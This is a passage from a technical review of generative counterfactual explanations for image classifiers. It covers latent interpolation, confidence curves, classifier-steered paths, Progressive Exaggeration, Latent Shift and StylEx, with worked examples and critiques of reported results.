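$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \nabla f(x(t))^{\top}\; J_G(z(t))\; \dot z(t)$$

The factor $\dot z(t)$ is the latent velocity, the direction and speed of movement in latent space. On a straight path it is always $z_1 - z_0$. The Jacobian $J_G$ contains the derivative of each pixel value with respect to each latent entry, so $J_G \dot z$ is the rate at which each pixel changes. The gradient $\nabla f$ contains the derivative of the logit difference with respect to each pixel. Multiplying $\nabla f$ and $J_G \dot z$ pixel by pixel and summing the products gives the slope. If only the class vector moves, the formula is the same with $c$ in place of $z$.

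A steep rise in confidence can therefore come from a classifier that responds strongly to a small change or from a generator that changes the image a lot at that point. Plotting the visible change between neighbouring images alongside the confidence can distinguish the two.

In the formula, a pixel contributes to the slope only as much as the generator changes it, so a path can miss features the classifier relies on. Suppose an X-ray classifier depends on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner. If the generator never learned to draw the mark, it won't affect the slope, however large the gradient at those pixels. A flat curve also doesn't prove that the classifier ignores everything that changed, because changes to the ears may have raised the logit while changes to the background lowered it by the same amount.

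Adding up the slopes along the path gives the total change:

$$\int_0^1 \frac{ds}{dt}\,dt = s(1) - s(0)$$

The total rise in confidence depends only on the two end images, so paths between them differ only in where the rise occurs. If the computed slopes along a path don't add up to this total, the steps were too coarse. The total doesn't determine how to divide the rise among the visible properties.

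### Two classifiers with the same curve

Suppose only two properties change on a path from a cat to a dog. The ear shape $a$ goes from 0 (pointed) to 1 (floppy), and the background $b$ goes from 0 (a sofa) to 1 (a lawn). Both change steadily, so $a = b = t$. Classifier A uses only the ears, and its logit for "dog" is $8a - 4$. Classifier B uses only the background, and its logit is $8b - 4$.

| Position $t$ | Logit of A and of B | Confidence of A and of B |
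|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.018 |
| 0.25 | −2 | 0.119 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.982 |

The curves are identical, although one classifier recognises dogs by their ears and the other recognises lawns. The chain rule shows why. In terms of the two properties, the slope is

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial a}\frac{da}{dt} + \frac{\partial s}{\partial b}\frac{db}{dt}$$

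which is $8 + 0$ for A and $0 + 8$ for B. The path reveals only the sum. A classifier that gives equal weight to both properties, with logit $4a + 4b - 4$, would have the same curve as well. More images or a finer scale wouldn't help, because every image on the path has the same value of $a$ and $b$.

Changing only the ears distinguishes A from B. If we start from the cat on the sofa and move only $a$ from 0 to 1, A's confidence rises from 0.018 to 0.982 and B's stays at 0.018. This test requires a way to change attributes separately in a trained generator. Repeating it from the dog end can reveal dependence that the first test misses. For example, a classifier with logit $8ab - 4$ needs both properties, so changing either one alone from the cat end has no effect, but removing either one at the dog end is enough to lose the dog label.

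The point where the curve crosses 0.5 is no more informative. Suppose the generator changes the ears slowly at first, so that $a = t^2$, while the background still changes as $b = t$. A's curve now crosses 0.5 where $8t^2 = 4$, at $t = 0.71$, and B's still crosses at $t = 0.5$, though neither classifier has changed. The two curves now differ, but they still don't show which property a classifier uses, since one that uses only the background, with logit $8b^2 - 4$, has exactly A's new curve.

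If both properties move as $t^2$, the path runs through the same images as before at a different speed. Both classifiers now cross at 0.71, but the image at the crossing is still the same one as in the table. That image is therefore more informative than its position, and a statement such as "the classifier switches 71% of the way to a dog" is meaningful only for a particular path and speed.

One can build a latent space in which the position does have a fixed meaning. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) trains a reversible mapping for handwritten digits, in which the midpoint between a 0 and a 7 is an image equally likely to come from either class under that model's probabilities. Another classifier's confidence may still cross 0.5 at a different point.

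### Flat stretches, third classes and the choice of endpoints

When the confidence $p$ is near 0 or 1, its curve can look flat while the logit is still climbing, because with two classes its slope is $p(1-p)$ times that of the logit difference. Plotting the logit difference below the confidence curve makes these changes visible. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) does something similar for text and tabular data, showing users the difference between the two classes' scores at every step of a path across the decision boundary. The confidence curve is still useful because a climb in the logit from 10 to 15 may look dramatic but makes practically no difference to the decision.

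With more than two classes, a third class may become prominent between the endpoints. Suppose that halfway from a cat to a dog the logits are 1 for cat, 1 for dog and 3 for fox. The probabilities are then 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. A plot of the confidence in "dog" shows 0.11, and a plot of the difference between the dog and cat logits shows 0, as if the classifier were undecided between cat and dog. Neither plot shows that the classifier favors fox. To see this, one has to record the outputs for all classes and plot every class that becomes prominent anywhere on the path.

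Such detours can occur even between two images of the same class. *Neural Expansion* (2026) trained a small network on MNIST handwritten digits and followed straight lines in pixel space from training images to test images of the same digit. On some of the lines between two 6s, the predicted class changed several times. A latent path would probably cause fewer detours because it passes through generated digits rather than pixel blends, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a classifier changes its label exactly once.

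The curve also depends on the pair of images used as endpoints. Going from a black cat on a sofa to a white dog on grass changes the colour and background as well as the animal, and another pair produces different changes. Running many pairs shows which visible changes repeatedly coincide with a rise in confidence. Varying what the pairs have in common is more useful than adding more pairs. If every dog in the sample stands on grass, even a thousand pairs can't separate the effect of the ears from that of the grass. Using two images with the same background removes this ambiguity, and choosing similar poses also tends to give better intermediate images.

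### Unrealistic images in the middle

If the halfway image is a smear with three ears, the classifier's output on it says little about how the classifier treats animals. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) shows how much the choice of path matters, using StyleGAN2. On a straight line between random vectors, the images in the middle had warped shapes, deformed textures and no clear class. The proposed remedy is a geodesic, the latent path with the least change in the resulting images. Up to details, such a path minimises

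$$\int_0^1 \left\lVert \frac{d}{dt}\,\phi\big(G(z(t))\big) \right\rVert^2 dt$$

where $\phi$ determines what counts as change. If $\phi$ is the image itself, the path keeps pixel changes small, and its middle was still an incoherent blend of both ends. Taking $\phi$ from the internal features of an ordinary classifier improved the content, but the images faded, the lighting shifted and the class still jumped. The best series came from the features of a robust classifier, one with training against adversarial changes.

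The comparison consists of four rows of pictures, so it illustrates the problem better than it measures the improvement. A subtler drawback is that the path, and therefore the confidence curve of the classifier under study, now depends on another network's measure of how large a change is.

A smooth confidence curve is no evidence that the path stays on the data manifold. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) blended pairs of real images from different classes pixel by pixel and tested models that classify an image by how probable it is under each class. With handwritten digits, the models gave the blends a low probability under both classes, as they should. With small colour photographs, the class probabilities shifted smoothly from one class to the other, and the models did not detect that the blends were unnatural. Somebody therefore has to look at the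 images, preferably before seeing the curve.

### The gap between a photograph and its reconstruction

When an endpoint is a photograph, the path starts from the generator's reconstruction of it, and the classifier may respond differently to the reconstruction than to the photograph. Chai, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Ensembling with Deep Generative Views*, measured this difference while trying to improve classifiers with generated variants of an image. They found each image's latent code with an encoder followed by up to 500 optimisation steps, which took 30 to 45 seconds per image.

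On aligned faces, a smile classifier was right on 93.6% of the photographs and 93.4% of the reconstructions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell from 95.04% to 84.68%. The reported loss on ImageNet was also substantial. For cars, 196 detailed classes had to be merged into three (SUV, sedan and cab) because the generator could not reproduce the details that identify a make and model. The worst reconstructions had text, large headgear, elaborate backgrounds or unusual poses.

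More optimisation doesn't reliably close the gap. Between 250 and 500 steps, the reconstructed faces became measurably more similar to the originals, but accuracy on smiles fell from 93.6% to 93.4%. Similar accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the classifier treats each face the same way, because some predictions may go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. An explanation therefore requires comparing each photograph's logits with those of its reconstruction. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) prints the classifier's probabilities for original images and their reconstructions side by side.

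Suppose the logit for "dog" is −4 on a photograph of a cat and −1 on its reconstruction. Inversion alone has moved the logit by 3, so a path that ends at 4 covers only 5 of the 8 units between the photograph and the endpoint. If the gap between photograph and reconstruction is large compared with the change along the path, it is better to improve the inversion or drop the image. Chai and colleagues narrowed the gap by training the classifier further on reconstructions, which suits their purpose but would change the classifier being explained here. Some explanation methods instead train the generator on the classifier's output, so that reconstructions preserve that output.

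Their experiment with adversarial examples shows a limit that better inversion would not remove. They altered pictures of faces to make the classifier misclassify them, then inverted the altered pictures. The reconstructions recovered much of the lost accuracy because the generator could not reproduce the adversarial pattern. This helps defend the classifier, but it also means that a path from the reconstruction cannot explain a decision caused by such a pattern.

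### Steep and smooth curves

The shape of the confidence curve depends heavily on the kind of input the classifier takes. In *Clarity*, Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022) trained 50 classifiers on images of handwritten digits and another 50 on latent vectors from a variational autoencoder with 16 latent dimensions. They then tested both groups along the same straight latent paths between two digits, using the autoencoder's decoder to turn each point into an image for the image classifiers.

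The image classifiers produced steep curves with long plateaus near 0 and 1, and some of these curves had several local maxima. The latent classifiers produced smooth, monotonically increasing curves, though these differed noticeably between classifiers.

Theobald and colleagues attribute the difference to where the data lie. In pixel space, the images of each digit form a cluster, and wide regions of unrealistic images separate the clusters. The training set has no examples in these regions, so an image classifier can put its boundary anywhere in them, and the training objective rewards a sharp boundary. The autoencoder gives most of its latent space to realistic digits and compresses the unrealistic regions into a thin layer. A latent path crosses that layer in a very short stretch, where the classifier's whole transition happens. In terms of the chain rule, the Jacobian is large there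 because a small latent step changes the image a lot.

They checked this by running the same image classifiers on two interpolations from a 5 to a 1, one along a line in pixel space and the other along a line in latent space. The transition was narrower in latent space, as the explanation predicts. But the contrast between the two groups of classifiers could also come from how much of each network was trained. Only a few small layers were trained in the latent classifiers, compared with the whole network in the image classifiers, and a smaller trained network may well produce smoother curves wherever its input comes from.

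The smooth curves describe latent classifiers, which differ from the image classifiers. They were right on about 96% of the test digits, compared with about 99% for the image classifiers, and they can respond only to what the encoder kept. Theobald and colleagues say that their method cannot debug somebody else's classifier. It is useful for building a classifier that is easier to explain from the start. For an existing image classifier, one should expect a steep curve with plateaus, and much of its shape may come from the generator.

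The plateaus and local maxima also affect methods that search the latent space for an image with a high target probability. Such a search can get stuck on a local maximum. It can also stop too early, because the probability rises to nearly 1 within a short distance once the transition begins, and the image there may not yet resemble any digit. In one example, going from 5 to 1, the search ended with an arbitrary symbol that the classifier classified as a 1.

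### Sampling images at a chosen confidence

Interpolation fixes a path of images and then measures the classifier's confidence along it. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reverses this. The user specifies a confidence, such as 0.7 for "corgi" and 0.3 for "loaf of bread", and the method searches for realistic images to which the classifier assigns those values.

Hardly any latent vector gives exactly 0.7, so a random search would practically never hit the target. Booth and colleagues therefore accept confidences near it. For one class with the target $p^*$, they sample latent vectors from

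$$p(z \mid p^*) \;\propto\; p(z)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(f(G(z)) - p^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $f$ here is the confidence and $\sigma$ is 0.05. The factor $p(z)$ favours latent vectors that are typical for the generator, and the other factor favours those whose confidence is close to the target. The sampler wanders through latent space and spends most of its time where the product is large. To find images that are ambiguous between two classes, they require the two probabilities to be nearly equal and to exceed every other class by about 0.5, which rules out the fox from the earlier example.

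*Bayes-TrEx* compared generating ambiguous images with searching a test set for them. Among 10,000 MNIST digits, only 12 had a confidence between 40% and 60% for each of two classes, and these covered 10 of the 45 possible pairs of digits. *Bayes-TrEx* generated examples for 38 pairs, but none for 0 and 7. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, it covered 28 pairs and the test set covered 12. Some of the generated images were ambiguous only to the classifier. The image between 3 and 7 was plainly a 7, and the one between a bag and a coat was a bag.

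These images came from a variational autoencoder. When Booth and colleagues used a GAN, whose pictures were sharper and closer to the real data, the search for ambiguous images failed. They suspected that it failed because the classifier was confident about every sharp, realistic picture. To test this, they deliberately trained a classifier to be undecided, and the same search with a GAN succeeded. This is fairly good evidence that the sampler did not cause the earlier failure. It also casts doubt on the middle of many confidence curves, where the classifier may give a value near 0.5 only because the generated image is blurry, and may not do so for any sharp picture.

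Another experiment replaced the path with a graded series of images, sampled at confidence levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The horizontal axis is then confidence, so the speed of a path no longer matters. In the series from 8 to 9, the digit's lower loop shrank towards a single stroke. In the series from T-shirt to trousers, two separate legs already appeared in samples with a target of 0.9 for "T-shirt", and most intermediate samples had short sleeves at the top and two legs at the bottom.

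However, samples at neighbouring levels show different garments, so sleeve length, width and brightness may vary between them for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Finding what the samples at each level share requires looking at many of them, and sampling is slow. At 1.18 seconds per MNIST sample, a run of 2,000 takes about 40 minutes. If sleeves and legs always vary together in the generator's images, a graded series is no better than a path at separating them.

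## Paths steered by the classifier, 2018 to 2021

Between 2018 and 2021, several groups used the classifier to set the direction of movement from a single starting image, with no second endpoint. When both endpoints are fixed in advance, the classifier only scores the images.

The chain rule shows how this works. For a given speed of movement through latent space, the logit rises fastest when the latent velocity points along

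$$J_G(z)^{\top}\,\nabla f(G(z))$$

This vector is the gradient of the logit with respect to the latent vector. Standard software computes it by working backwards through the classifier and the generator. Repeatedly taking a small step along the gradient and recomputing it produces a path steered by the classifier.

Steering the path by the classifier can distinguish classifiers that look identical on a fixed path. In the earlier example, classifier A's logit, $8a - 4$, depended on the ears, and classifier B's, $8b - 4$, depended on the background. If the latent space has one coordinate for each property, the gradient is $(8, 0)$ for A and $(0, 8)$ for B. Starting from the cat on the sofa, A's path changes only the ears and B's changes only the background. This advantage disappears if the latent space entangles the two properties. For example, if one coordinate both makes the ears floppy and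 turns the sofa into a lawn, A's path will replace the sofa too.

### Searching from a single image

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2018), in *xGEMs*, used steering to find one changed image with a different label. They start from the latent vector of a real image $x^*$ and look for

$$\tilde{x} = G\Big(\arg\min_{z}\; \mathcal{L}(x^*, G(z)) + \lambda\,\ell(f(G(z)), y_{tar})\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference from the original and $\ell$ is the classifier's error relative to the target label $y_{tar}$. This is close to Wachter's formula for counterfactual explanations, but the search runs over latent vectors. It moves in small gradient steps until the label switches. The generator's training doesn't involve the classifier, so one generator can serve for comparing several classifiers.

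A two-dimensional example shows how the latent search differs from an adversarial attack. The data lie on a parabola, and a straight line separates the classes. The attack leaves the parabola to cross the line, while the latent search follows the parabola to the other side.

Joshi and colleagues used the method to look for bias in two hair-colour classifiers. One was trained on all the black-haired and blond faces in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the other only on black-haired men and blond women. A separate classifier checked whether the person's apparent gender had changed along with the hair in each changed image. Apparent gender changed in 17.0% of cases for the ordinary classifier and 43.2% for the biased one. Among blond women, the shares were 4.8% and 50.2%.

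However, even with the ordinary classifier, 45.5% of black-haired men changed gender as their hair became blond, possibly because the generator was trained on few blond men. A change in gender is therefore not evidence of bias in itself, and the test is informative because it compares the two classifiers.

The search needs the classifier's gradients, which the owner of a commercial system may not provide. *A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI* (2020) instead uses an evolutionary search, which tries latent vectors using only the classifier's outputs. Adding momentum, so that the search tends to continue in directions that have worked, reduced the number of classifier runs by 19%.

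### Learning to make the change

A search has to start afresh for every image. Samangouei, Saeedi and colleagues, in *ExplainGAN*, also from 2018, instead trained a network that makes the change in one pass. For an image $x$, it produces a transformed image $t$ of the opposite class and a mask $m$ that marks where to use it. The composite image is

$$C = x \odot (1 - m) + t \odot m$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Training optimises the sum

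$$\mathcal{L}_{GAN} + \mathcal{L}_{classifier} + \mathcal{L}_{recon} + \mathcal{L}_{prior}$$

The GAN loss makes the images realistic, the classifier loss makes the classifier give the composite the opposite label, and the reconstruction loss trains the network to reproduce its input. The prior keeps the mask small, smooth and nearly binary, and keeps the transformed image equal to the original outside the mask. Samangouei and colleagues wanted local changes because a viewer can't tell which changes affected the label if every pixel changes slightly.

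They applied the method to a classifier that distinguishes two standard ultrasound views of the heart. The changes mainly involved the right ventricle and the pericardium, the sac around the heart, but not the right atrium. To test the transformed images, they trained a classifier on them and measured its accuracy on real images. It reached 97.3%, compared with 99.7% when trained on the original images. The transformed images clearly contain features that distinguish the two views, but this test doesn't show that the original classifier uses the same features. The mask also makes the method unsuitable for finding diffuse cues such as lighting.

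### One direction for every image

Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, looked for a single latent direction that works for all images. They studied MemNet, a network that predicts how memorable a picture is, and used BigGAN as the generator. With $A$ as MemNet's score, $y$ as the class of object and $\alpha$ as the requested change in score, they learned the direction $\theta$ that minimises

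$$\mathbb{E}_{z,y,\alpha}\Big[\big(A(G(z + \alpha\theta,\, y)) - (A(G(z, y)) + \alpha)\big)^2\Big]$$

The class stays fixed, so a cheeseburger remains a cheeseburger while its predicted memorability changes. As the score rises, objects become larger, rounder and more central, scenes become simpler, and pictures become brighter and more colourful. Dogs' eyes sometimes become more expressive. Goetschalckx and colleagues used separate tools to measure all of these features except the eyes and found that they increased along the path.

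They also tested whether the changes affected people's memory. Online workers watched a series of pictures and pressed a key when one reappeared. Raising $\alpha$ by 0.1 increased the odds of recognising a repeated picture by about 21%. This is much stronger evidence than the rise in MemNet's score, because the workers had no part in choosing the direction. It doesn't show which of the changes mattered, so they learned another direction that enlarges the object and repeated the memory test. Enlargement also improved memory, mainly when the object became larger than in the original picture. Judging by the pictures, though, the memorability direction seemed to do more than enlarge the object.

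The method works only on images that the generator itself has made, and it moves every latent vector the same way. *Discovering Multiple and Diverse Directions for Cognitive Image Properties* (2022) learned several directions instead. In its comparison, predicted memorability rose by 0.90 per unit of $\alpha$, against 0.52 for GANalyze. Since the GANalyze objective sets a target rise of exactly 1 per unit, these figures mainly show how well the training met its target and give little evidence of what makes a picture memorable.

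### Requesting a confidence

*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla and colleagues, ICLR 2020) lets the user request a version of an image that would produce a chosen classifier confidence. For example, the user can supply a photograph of a face and request a version of the same face that the classifier would label "smiling" with a confidence of 0.8.

The method divides the range of confidence from 0 to 1 into equal bins. With a width of 0.1, there are ten. For an image $x$ with confidence $f(x)$ and a requested change $\delta$, let $c(x, \delta)$ be the number of the bin that contains $f(x) + \delta$. An encoder $E$ turns the image into a latent vector, and the generator receives this vector together with the bin number:

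$$x_\delta = G\big(E(x),\; c(x, \delta)\big)$$

The bin number enters every block of the generator. Requesting the bins in order produces versions of the same image that span the confidence range. Training combines four losses.

**The adversarial loss** makes the images realistic. The discriminator receives an image and a bin number, and learns to tell real images in that bin from generated ones. This trains the generator to produce images that resemble the real images to which the classifier gives about the requested confidence. The discriminator also takes the order of the bins into account.

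**The KL loss** makes the classifier's output match the request. With $p = f(x) + \delta$ as the requested confidence and $q = f(x_\delta)$ as the confidence the classifier actually gives, it is

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If the user requests 0.8 and the classifier gives 0.8, the loss is 0. If it gives 0.6, the loss is about 0.09, and training adjusts the generator's weights to reduce it.

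**The reconstruction loss** applies when the requested change is zero. The generator should then return the original image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \lVert x - G(E(x),\, c(x, 0)) \rVert_1$$

**The cycle loss** makes changes reversible. It feeds the changed image back in, requests the original bin and compares the result with the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cyc} = \lVert x - G(E(x_\delta),\, c(x, 0)) \rVert_1$$

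Together, the reconstruction and cycle losses make the generator less likely to produce a different person when it adds a smile. Singla and colleagues gave each of these losses a weight of 100, compared with 1 for each of the other losses. In an experiment on age, a face-recognition network matched 72.2% of the changed faces to the originals when both losses were in place, and none when both were removed.

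### Faces and hearts

Singla and colleagues tested the method on about 200,000 faces from CelebA and 224,000 chest X-rays from CheXpert, all at 128 by 128 pixels. The classifiers identified smiling and youth in the faces, and cardiomegaly, an abnormal enlargement of the heart, in the X-rays.

They compared image quality with that of xGEM using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures the difference between the features a standard network extracts from real and generated images, so lower values are better. The FID was 35.8 with their method and 106.3 with xGEM for smiling, 53.4 and 117.9 for age, and 58.1 and 326.3 for cardiomegaly. However, xGEM used a variational autoencoder, which tends to blur images, so much of the difference probably comes from the generator rather than the steering method.

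The method preserved faces better than it preserved X-rays. After the method changed a person's smile, the face-recognition network matched 85.3% of the faces to their originals. In X-rays, the lungs kept their general shape and size, but finer details such as the collar bones were often lost.

Heart size provides an independent check on the X-ray experiment, because doctors use it to diagnose cardiomegaly and nobody had given the generator that measurement. Singla and colleagues outlined the hearts with a separate network and found that average heart size grew with the requested confidence. The change was significant both from healthy to abnormal and from abnormal to healthy. Compared with real hearts of the same predicted class, the generated healthy hearts did not differ significantly in average size at the 1% level, but the generated abnormal hearts did. The generator therefore changed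 heart size in the direction doctors would expect, but may not have changed it by the right amount.

The sequel, *Explaining the black-box smoothly* (Singla, Eslami and colleagues, 2023), applies the approach to more findings in chest X-rays. A heatmap can highlight the lower lung both when there is fluid around the lung and when there is fluid within it. Comparing the normal and abnormal versions of an X-ray can show more, such as the meniscus, the curved upper edge formed by fluid around the lung.

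### A planted bias

To test whether the method reveals bias, Singla and colleagues trained two classifiers to detect smiles. All smiling faces in the biased classifier's training data were male, while the unbiased classifier's data had an even distribution of gender. The researchers then generated explanations for both and used a separate gender classifier to compare each generated face with the original. The table gives the share of explanations in which gender changed.

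| Smile classifier | Explanations towards "smiling" | Explanations towards "not smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | 12% | 35% |
| Unbiased | 7% | 8% |

Compared with the unbiased classifier, the planted bias added 27 percentage points in one direction but only 5 in the other. The test detects the bias when averaged over many images, but someone who looked only at explanations towards "smiling" could easily miss it.

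The experiment with human annotators was less successful. They looked at series of generated faces and chose whether only the smile changed or both the smile and the gender did. They chose "smile and gender" only 12.5% of the time for the biased classifier and never for the unbiased one. Nevertheless, the paper reports an accuracy of 93.75% under the heading of bias detection.

The 93.75% figure doesn't measure detection of bias, because the scoring counted "smile" as the only correct answer for both classifiers. It is the average of the annotators' scores, 87.5% on the biased classifier and 100% on the unbiased one. Someone who never noticed a change of gender would have scored 100%, and every correct observation of the bias lowered the score. If "smile and gender" had been the correct answer for the biased classifier, the average would have been 56.25%, compared with 50% for always answering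 "smile".

Even that alternative is too strict, since the gender did not change in every series. Singla and colleagues say that the annotators noticed the bias about as often as their automatic measure detected it, and that the difference is much easier to see when explanations for both classifiers appear side by side. But an auditor rarely has an unbiased copy of the classifier for comparison.

### What training builds into the curve

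Singla and colleagues plot the confidence they requested against the confidence the classifier gave. The classifier's confidence rises almost exactly as requested for age and less precisely for smiling and cardiomegaly. The KL loss penalises the generator whenever the classifier's confidence differs from the requested value, so training partly builds in a smooth, rising curve. The plot is therefore weaker evidence of how the classifier responds to gradual change than the confidence curve of an ordinary interpolation.

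Suppose one classifier depends on ears and another on lawns, and both switch abruptly from "cat" to "dog". A generator trained on either classifier can learn to change the image very slightly near the switch and more elsewhere, and both plots will then approach the same straight line. The line shows that the generator has learned its task, but only the visible changes in the images can be evidence of how the classifiers differ.

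The KL loss trains the generator to match the requested confidence, but giving it more weight made the images less realistic. In Singla and colleagues' experiment on age, the overall FID rose from 44.9 with a weight of 0 to 53.4, 62.4 and 71.2 with weights of 1, 10 and 100.

The visible changes also need checking, because the generator trains on the classifier's gradients and could partly produce the requested confidence with a faint pattern like that of an adversarial example. A viewer would then attribute the whole change in confidence to the smile. The discriminator discourages such patterns but may miss them.

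The adversarial loss can also add features that don't affect the classifier's output. If most dogs in the training photographs stand on grass, most real images with a high confidence in "dog" will show grass. The discriminator will then rate generated images for those bins as more realistic if they show grass, even if the classifier uses only the ears. The cycle loss doesn't rule this out, because the generator may still be able to restore the sofa when it reconstructs the original image. This may explain some of the gender changes for the unbiased smile classifier, though the gender classifier may also have made mistakes.

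In *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis*, Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues (2022) raise the related objection that many different changes can produce the same desired prediction. The search for one can therefore introduce irrelevant features, particularly if the classifier is poorly calibrated. One can check for this by editing one visible feature at a time.

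Singla and colleagues defend training a model on both the data and the classifier by arguing that an explanation should depend on both. They are right that some knowledge of the data is necessary, since a search guided by the classifier alone tends to end in an adversarial example. But a generator can learn the data without the classifier, as in xGEM, so their argument supports training on realistic images more than it supports training the generator to produce images with a requested classifier confidence. The latter training does give the user control over the confidence, making it possible to generate versions of one image at evenly spaced confidences, which are easy to compare. StylEx, the method of *Explaining in Style*, also uses the classifier in training but afterwards varies single style coordinates.

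### Latent shift

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, kept the generator and the classifier separate, as guided diffusion models often do today. They had practical reasons. GANs are difficult to train, and a method that trains the generator and classifier together can't use existing models. Their method needs only a plain autoencoder, with an encoder $E$ and a decoder $D$, and any classifier that provides gradients. It encodes an X-ray as $z = E(x)$, computes the gradient of the prediction once and moves along it:

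$$z_\lambda = z + \lambda\,\frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}, \qquad x'_\lambda = D(z_\lambda)$$

A positive $\lambda$ exaggerates the features that raise the prediction, and a negative one reduces them. The path is a straight line, as in linear interpolation, but its direction depends on the image and the classifier. Playing the decoded images in order gives a short animation.

The autoencoder is trained without the classifier, so the shape of the curve along this line is again a measurement. Cohen and colleagues still choose the curve's range, by searching for values of $\lambda$ at which the prediction has fallen by 30% and risen by 5%. They chose a larger fall than rise because diseases were easiest to see when the series removed them. The search is also meant to stop if the prediction turns back up while it should be falling, which hides any reversal beyond that point.

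With a fixed autoencoder, differences between explanations of the same image come from the classifiers. Two classifiers that detected an enlarged heart gave different animations. One appeared to rely mainly on the side of the heart at the left of the image, and the other on both sides. Cohen and colleagues also reset a classifier's layers to random values, one after another. The heatmaps they derived from latent shift diverged from the originals faster than gradient-based heatmaps did, which is good evidence that the latent shift heatmaps depend on what the classifier has learned.

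The results depended heavily on the size of the latent vector. With a large one, the changes were spotty and had no clear relation to the disease. With a smaller one, the heart visibly grew and shrank, but if the vector was too small, the ribs disappeared. Cohen and colleagues chose a vector of 4,608 numbers.

Reconstruction evidently also removes some of the information the classifier uses. Before any shift, passing an X-ray through the autoencoder lowered the average prediction by 0.12 for images with the disease and by 0.04 for images without it. For one classifier, the average prediction for fluid around the lung fell from 0.54 to 0.32.

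To test whether the animations help doctors, Cohen and colleagues showed 240 X-rays to two radiologists with 2 and 12 years of experience. The classifier had predicted a disease in every image and was wrong in half of them. The radiologists saw each image once with three gradient-based heatmaps and once with a latent-shift heatmap and animation. Each time, they rated their confidence in the prediction from 1 to 5.

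When the prediction was correct, latent shift raised the readers' confidence by an average of 0.15 points, a small but statistically significant increase ($p = 0.01$). When the prediction was wrong, a useful explanation should have lowered their confidence, but it rose by 0.04 points, which was not significant ($p = 0.57$). Cohen and colleagues had expected lower ratings for wrong predictions and were concerned about overconfidence, though they noted that some of the labels may have been incorrect. Two readers are too few to show whether latent shift helps radiologists recognise errors.

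Their comments were more encouraging about finding the cause of an error. Both preferred latent shift to the heatmaps. One suspected that the classifier was predicting pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall, only because the image showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The heatmaps for pneumothorax also barely overlapped with the areas that experts had marked. This makes the suspicion plausible, but the low resolution of the images could also explain the poor overlap. Removing only the tube from the images would be a more direct test.

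## Changing one visual attribute at a time

Along a steered path, a face may gain a smile, lighter hair and softer light within the same few images. In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues argue that a smooth transformation between classes can't isolate individual attributes because it changes all the relevant ones at once. In their comparison on a classifier of lions and cheetahs, GANalyze changed the relevant attributes together. Their method, StylEx, makes several altered versions of a picture, each with one attribute changed, such as the shape of the ears.

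According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), each counterfactual image should ideally change a single concept, and the images made from one photograph should together reveal all the features the classifier uses.

### Style coordinates

StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, in which a small network first converts a random vector $z$ into an intermediate vector $w$, each with 512 entries. For each layer of the generator, a learned linear map then turns $w$ into a list of style coordinates. The version that makes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 9,088 style coordinates across all layers.

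Each style coordinate controls the strength of one feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly a learned pattern is present at each place in the image. If the pattern belongs to the pupils, changing the coordinate alters the pupils but not the fur. Changing an entry of $w$ usually affects many patterns together, because each entry feeds into the style coordinates of every layer.

*StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) found that the style coordinates are significantly less entangled than StyleGAN2's other latent spaces. However, the training doesn't require a pattern to match a property that people have a word for. Youth, for example, may well depend on several coordinates, because it shows in the skin, the hair and the shape of the face.

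### Training a generator for one classifier

An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns without the classifier, so it may have no coordinate for the feature the classifier uses. StylEx therefore trains a new generator for each classifier. One training step works as follows:

1. An encoder $E$ turns a training image $x$ into a vector $w$.
2. The classifier $C$ processes the same image, and the program appends its output $C(x)$ to $w$.
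3. Linear maps turn the combined vector into style coordinates, from which the generator makes a reconstruction $x'$.
4. The program computes the training loss and adjusts the encoder, the generator and a discriminator. The classifier stays as it is.

The loss is a sum of four terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \mathcal{L}_{cls}$$

The adversarial loss makes the images realistic, and $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ is a standard StyleGAN2 term that keeps the response to small latent steps even. The reconstruction loss compares $x'$ with $x$ in three ways: pixel by pixel, by the features a standard network extracts, and by the vectors the encoder gives them. The classifier loss compares the classifier's outputs on the two images:

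$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} = D_{KL}\big[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\big]$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of an eye a 0.9 probability of disease. The loss is about 0.01 if the classifier gives the reconstruction 0.85, but 1.36 if it gives the reconstruction 0.2 because the generator left out the diseased spot. So training directly penalises the gap between photograph and reconstruction that can spoil an interpolation.

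Progressive Exaggeration used a similar loss to train the generator to produce whatever confidence the user requested. Here the loss applies only to reconstructions, so the change in confidence when someone later moves a single coordinate is measured rather than trained for. As with the earlier methods, the generator could satisfy the loss partly by adding a faint pattern that nobody notices.

### The AttFind search

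Most of the style coordinates have little effect on the classifier. To find the ones that matter for a class $y$, Lang and colleagues use a search called AttFind. It starts from a set of images that the classifier assigns to other classes. In every image, it moves each coordinate up and down, one at a time, and records the change in the logit of $y$. It then repeats three steps until it has found a chosen number of attributes or has no images left:

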